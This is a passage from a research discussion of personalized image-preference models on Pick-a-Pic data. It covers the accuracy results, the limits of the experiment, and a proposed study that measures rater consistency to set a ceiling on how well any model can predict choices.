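The top row is the cleanest test of the model U_u(x) = w_u · s(x), because both columns use the same scores. Personal weights alone add about 8 points. Many dimensions don't seem essential. The full method reached 75.3% with 20 dimensions and 77.1% with 50, and then stopped improving.

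The experiment still leaves out two of the three models. Its dimensions are unnamed, so it doesn't show whether four familiar qualities would work as well as 50 learned ones. It also doesn't test individual models that do more than weight shared scores. The pooled baseline is a single set of weights on PAT's own scores, not a strong pooled scorer. PickScore wouldn't be a fair replacement because its training data included choices by the same users.

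Pick-a-Pic users also wrote their own prompts, so most of them judged different images. Someone who always asks for portraits may get different weights from someone who asks for landscapes, even if their tastes are the same. Maerten and colleagues avoid this problem by having several people rate each image. A new study could do the same, ask each person to rate several qualities and make an overall choice, and keep all images for some prompts out of the training data.

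A study should also show raters some pairs twice to measure how consistent they are. Suppose a rater picks their favourite in any pair 80% of the time. They will give the same answer twice in only 68% of cases, and no model can predict more than 80% of their choices. Without knowing that limit, a researcher who sees 77% accuracy can't tell whether the model has missed part of the rater's taste or the remaining errors come from the rater's inconsistency.
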